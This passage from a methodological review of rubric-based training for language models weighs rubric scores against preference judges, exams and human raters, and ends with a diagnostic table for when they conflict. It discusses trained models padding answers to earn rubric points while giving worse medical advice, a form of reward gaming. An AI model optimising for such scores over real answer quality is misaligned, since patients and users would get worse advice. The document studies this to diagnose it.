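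| Dialogue | GPT-5.6-luna | 81 | 114 | 99 | 44.9% | 46.9% |
| Writing | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 8 | 292 | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Writing | GPT-5.6-luna | 4 | 30 | 266 | 1.4% | 6.3% |

The paper's percentages exclude ties and average the three runs, so they can differ slightly from the totals. In medicine, both judges preferred the base model, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it outright in fewer than half of the pairs. Its 65.7% preference for the base model also varied by about 13 points between runs, so three runs are too few to rule out an even split. GPT-5.6-luna's preference is much clearer and more consistent.

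In science, the judges contradict each other almost completely, and they seem to disagree about how much a more complete answer is worth. Training raised the science model's score on ResearchQA, which rewards coverage, from 51.8 to 62.9. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked the same answers one criterion at a time, almost none of the trained model's answers that it had preferred passed the criterion against redundancy, compared with 35% to 42% of the base model's answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore preferred the longer answers despite marking them as redundant, while GPT-5.6-luna did not prefer them.

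In dialogue, DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly preferred the trained model, while GPT-5.6-luna was almost evenly split. In writing, both judges strongly preferred the trained model, in agreement with the rubric. Judges that simply penalized length would not have preferred it, because the writing model's rubrics also reward extra material.

In medicine, the judges also disagreed about the paper's ProRubric models, which were trained on grouped criteria with failure clauses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric in 132 pairs and the base model in 64, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred ProRubric in 40 and the base model in 162. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's preferences conflicted with its own marks on the physicians' criteria, where it had scored ProRubric 17 points lower than the base model for appropriateness.

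A further comparison limited answers to 2,048 tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, ProRubric beat the weighted-sum model in 83% of decided pairs in medicine and 79% in science. Because the comparison was not with the base model, it doesn't show whether that model would keep its advantage if answers were equally long. A shared limit also doesn't make answers equally long. The weighted-sum model's medical answers normally average 11,700 characters, which is usually more than 2,048 tokens. Many may have been cut off mid-sentence, which would count against them for reasons unrelated to their advice.

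### Cases where the measurements agree

Tian and colleagues found that the preference check and the rubric score agreed in a study of video scripts. In their method, RARE, the rubric changes during training. When all eight scripts for a request get full marks on a criterion, it no longer helps to rank them, so GPT-5.4 can replace it. In one example, every script included the elements the user had requested, so GPT-5.4 replaced that criterion with one that required the plot to explain its supernatural events. A script that merely called its ghost a fear of failure got no credit.

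The best version replaced such criteria with ones that penalize a flaw found in some of the scripts. It scored 75.8 out of 100 on a fixed set of twelve measures, compared with 72.0 for a model trained on unchanging rubrics and 63.7 for the base model. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 then compared scripts from the two trained models for 596 requests, with the scripts' sources hidden. Both preferred RARE's scripts for all three types of video, and more than 80% of their verdicts stayed the same when the order of the scripts changed.

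Five doctoral students in computer science also compared 60 pairs, with three students judging each pair. The majority preferred RARE in 38 pairs and the other model in 13, while 9 were ties or had no majority. Counting each of those 9 as half a win gives RARE a win rate of 70.8%, with a 95% interval of 60.0% to 80.8%. The students agreed fairly well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

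This is good evidence that one way of using rubrics beats another, but it doesn't compare rubric training with no training. If both models had learned to pad their scripts, the padding would largely cancel out in the comparison. The check is also less independent than it appears. GPT-5.4 both wrote the training rubrics and gave the test scores, and the students' instructions covered fulfilling the request, story coherence, filmability and dramatic effect, which nearly match the test's four measures.

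Weng and colleagues provide a closer comparison because their 150-pair check compared a trained model with its own base model. The trained model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had improved on all three benchmarks that supplied the prompts: from 2.7 to 4.1 on Arena-Hard, from 37.8 to 44.9 on Creative Writing and from 50.4 to 59.3 on WritingBench. Both the judge models and the human annotators preferred its answers, so the check supports the direction of those gains.

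The overall rating and the checking programs in that study's reward might have prevented the kind of decline seen in medicine, since an overall rating can penalize an answer that meets every criterion but reads badly. The study can't confirm this because nobody ran a preference check on the version trained on rubrics alone. That version scored 57.9 on WritingBench, slightly below the full version's 59.3.

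These cases of agreement come mainly from creative writing and general requests, while the clearest conflicts come from medicine. A script or story usually has room for more detail, but the same amount of extra material can do more harm in a medical answer, where the reader needs to find a decision and trust it.

### Whether the rubric or the reader is wrong

When one answer scores higher on a rubric but a reader prefers another, the verdicts alone don't show which is right. Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. The base model replies in four sentences, advising fluids, rest and a call to the doctor if the fever lasts. The trained model replies with two pages that include a warning that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent medical attention. The longer reply scores higher on the rubric because of that warning, but a preference judge picks the shorter one because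 it is clear. The rubric score is right in this case, because the missing warning could matter a great deal.

Now suppose the short reply opens with the warning, while the long one puts it in the ninth paragraph and also gives the wrong dose of a medicine. A rubric with 30 inclusion criteria may still favour the long reply. The preference judge will still favour the short one, and this time the judge is right. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so someone has to examine the answers to find out which verdict is correct.

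There are good reasons to think the rubrics missed real faults in the medical experiments. The RubricHub criteria gave little weight to avoiding errors or irrelevant material, and the judges without a rubric found more of both. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two other judges with different instructions also preferred the base model, and the trained model's score fell on the physicians' consensus criteria, which do not just measure length. Tian and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since criteria aimed at flaws improved scripts more than criteria aimed at desired qualities (75.8 against 74.0).

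But there is also evidence that preference judges penalized length too heavily. Mahmoud and colleagues gave their judges instructions that favoured short answers with few claims. If only completeness, correctness and safety counted, and counted equally, the changes of +1.07, −0.85 and −0.15 would nearly cancel out. On HealthBench, the same calculation slightly favours the trained model. The overall grade was a separate judgement rather than an average, but the calculation shows how much the verdict can depend on the weight given to brevity.

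The judges may also have overlooked missing content. The trained model's answers earned only 42.7% of the available rubric weight, compared with 29.2% for the base model. Yet judges without a rubric gave the trained model 5.63 out of 7 for completeness, where 4 means that an answer covers about half of the relevant topics. Either the rubrics list much that a good answer doesn't need, as the one for the vitamin B1 question does, or judges without a list fail to notice what is absent, as they might with a missing drug interaction.

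One way to explain the disagreement is to show clinicians the unmet criteria for a sample of prompts and ask which ones should have affected the advice. If they consider most of the criteria unnecessary, the rubric requires too much. If they find many important omissions that the preference judges didn't mention, the judges need a short list of points to check, written by people who haven't seen the training rubrics.

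The two measurements could also both be accurate. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the trained model's answers as redundant but still chose them for their completeness. A student revising for an exam might make the same choice, but a researcher looking up one fact might not. The developer then has to decide whose preference matters for the intended use, because better marking can't resolve a difference in what readers want.

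### Tests with exact answers

A test with an answer key provides a third measurement that doesn't depend on a judge's taste. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a version of MedQA, the medical exam, with 1,273 questions. GPQA-Diamond, the science exam, has 198. On either exam, a longer explanation earns no extra credit, and points for tone or thoroughness can't offset a wrong choice.

Such exams can show whether training has damaged a model's knowledge. The weighted sum lowered Qwen3-4B's MedQA score by 2.6 points. The larger Qwen3-8B scored about the same after training (68.9) as before (69.0), although its appropriateness score fell by 33 points. The larger model's worse advice evidently didn't come from lost medical knowledge, at least as far as MedQA measures it.

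Good exam results therefore can't establish that the advice is good. Conversely, the 4B model trained to imitate RubricHub's published answers had the highest appropriateness score among the models of that size in the paper's medical experiments, but it scored only 59.5 on MedQA, below both the base model and the weighted-sum model. A multiple-choice exam supplies the possible answers and usually all the facts needed to choose between them. A patient's message may leave out the most important fact, and the model has to decide whether to ask for it, how urgent the situation is and what to put first.

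Exams can also be too small to detect modest changes. At a score of 45%, the 95% margin of error on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions is about 7 points. The three science models trained with the weighted sum scored 46.8, 48.0 and 39.4, although only the random seed differed between their training runs. Their average was 3.6 points above the base model's score, which is weak evidence of an improvement. MedQA is more precise, with a margin of about 2.6 points at a score of 65%. Comparing models on the same questions can narrow these margins, but it doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

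Weng and colleagues used exams to check whether training on open-ended tasks had harmed reasoning. Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores changed little. They rose from 96.4 to 96.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and from 80.7 to 81.3 on AIME (a harder mathematics competition), and fell from 62.8 to 62.1 on GPQA-Diamond. GLM-4.7-Flash improved on all three, including a rise from 51.6 to 58.7 on GPQA-Diamond. These results make serious damage to reasoning unlikely, but they don't help explain the human preference result, because that check used a different model.

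A program can test part of instruction following directly. Weng and colleagues found that the model in their preference check rose from 57.1 to 69.2 on IFEval, where programs check requirements such as word counts. This is direct evidence of a useful skill, although the training reward had included similar checks. Few such checks exist in medicine. A program could check a dose against a table, but not whether a frightened parent would understand when to go to the hospital.

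When a preference check and a rubric disagree, a large drop in the model's exam score makes lost knowledge a likely cause, provided the model still answers in a format the test can parse. A stable score rules out little besides lost knowledge, and it doesn't help distinguish a faulty rubric from a preference judge that dislikes long answers.

### From a pattern of results to a likely cause

The table below lists possible causes for several patterns of results. A plus means a measurement favours the trained model, a minus means it favours the base model, and a zero means there is little difference. A question mark means the result is unknown.

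| Training judge | Reference judges, same rubric | Held-out criteria | Rubric-free judges | People | Likeliest cause | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0 or − | 0 or − | 0 or − | ? | Judge error | Experts mark the criteria on which the judges disagree |
| + | + | − | − | − or ? | Missing criteria or compensation | Re-mark the same answers with grouped criteria, then with an added criterion |
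| + | + | + | − | ? | Both rubrics share a gap, or the preference judges dislike length | Match the lengths, use a plainer instruction and ask people |
| + | + | + | − | + | Bias in the preference judges | Compare their verdicts with people's on these pairs |
| + | + | − | + | ? | Judges value completeness more than the held-out criteria do | Ask the people who would use the answers |
| + | + | + | + | − | Rubrics and judge models share a taste, perhaps for length | Reverse the lengths and ask people which faults they see |
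| + | + | + | + | + | Better answers | Reverse the lengths and look for lost knowledge with an exam |

The developer should start with the reference judges, because re-marking existing answers takes little effort and an inaccurate training judge can affect every later step. Such checks have found inaccurate training judges before. Mahmoud and colleagues cite *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) for the concern that gains graded by the model itself may not carry over to stronger judges.

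If the reference judges confirm the gain but the base model scores higher on held-out criteria and preference judges prefer it, the rubric is the most likely cause. The developer can then rescore the existing answers with two changed versions of the rubric, one that groups the criteria and one that adds a criterion. If grouping the criteria reverses the result, points for easy items were probably making up for missed essentials. If only the added criterion reverses it, the original rubric probably left something out. Retraining with the changed rubric is a stronger test, because a model may find new ways to raise the new score, but it takes far more compute.

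Each sign in the table should be based on a confidence interval. A 53% win rate on 150 pairs should be marked as zero because its interval includes 50%. If judge models contradict each other, as they did in science, averaging their win rates would hide the disagreement. The developer should leave a question mark in that cell and find out whether the judges noticed different faults or weighted the same faults differently.

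A disagreement can also have more than one cause. In the weak-judge medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the gain was real but much smaller under the reference judges than under the training judge, and GPT-5.4 without a rubric preferred the base model by a wide margin. Judge error and a faulty rubric probably both contributed. The strong-judge run has much less judge error, so it is the better case for studying a faulty rubric.

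### Diagnosing the medical reversal

The strong-judge medical run matches the third row of the table. Rubric scores rose under both the training judge and the reference judges, and so did the HealthBench score, which is based on physicians' criteria not used in training. But the judges without a rubric preferred the base model, and no human readers compared the answers. According to the table, the two likely explanations are that both rubrics share a gap or that the preference check penalized length too much.

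A shared gap is plausible because HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria also mostly reward responses for what they include, though less heavily than RubricHub's. The consensus criteria would be a better test, but Mahmoud and colleagues don't report those scores separately. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports them for a Qwen3-4B model that was also trained on RubricHub's medical prompts with a weighted sum. That model's score fell by more than half on the consensus criteria while rising on the conversation-specific ones. If the model in the reversal behaved the same way, its results would move from the third row to the second row, which indicates a faulty rubric.

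That evidence comes from a different model, with a different training judge and answers about twice as long, so the decline in the strong-judge run may well have been smaller. The rubric probably rewarded answers with real faults, mainly padding and more false claims. But the 78.4% preference for the base model probably overstates how much worse those answers were, because the judges' instructions favoured short answers and the two models were roughly even on completeness, correctness and safety.

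Three further measurements would test this reading, and the first two need no new training:

- Reference judges could score the existing HealthBench answers on the consensus criteria alone. A fall would support the explanation that the rubric is faulty.
- The same preference judges could compare the 500 pairs again with a plainer instruction that doesn't mention long lists or grade conciseness separately. If the base model's win rate dropped from 78% to near 50%, much of the original preference would have come from the instructions.
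- Clinicians and patients could compare about 200 randomly chosen pairs. If they preferred the base model in 60% of them, the 95% interval would run from about 53% to 67%, enough to confirm the direction of the reversal but not its size.

The clinicians should also read the answers to some of the 304 prompts where the trained model won with the rubric and the base model won without it. For each prompt, they should note whether the shorter answer left out something important or the longer one contained a harmful error. The developer must leave these extra pairs out of the win rate, because it would have chosen them for their conflicting results.

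Comparing answers of equal length would help explain the preference, but it can't replace comparing the original answers. Padding may be one of the trained model's faults, and shortening its answers would remove that fault before anyone judged them. If the base model's advantage disappeared at equal length, the developer would know that length was the main problem and could try a length limit in training, but patients using the current model would still receive the long answers.
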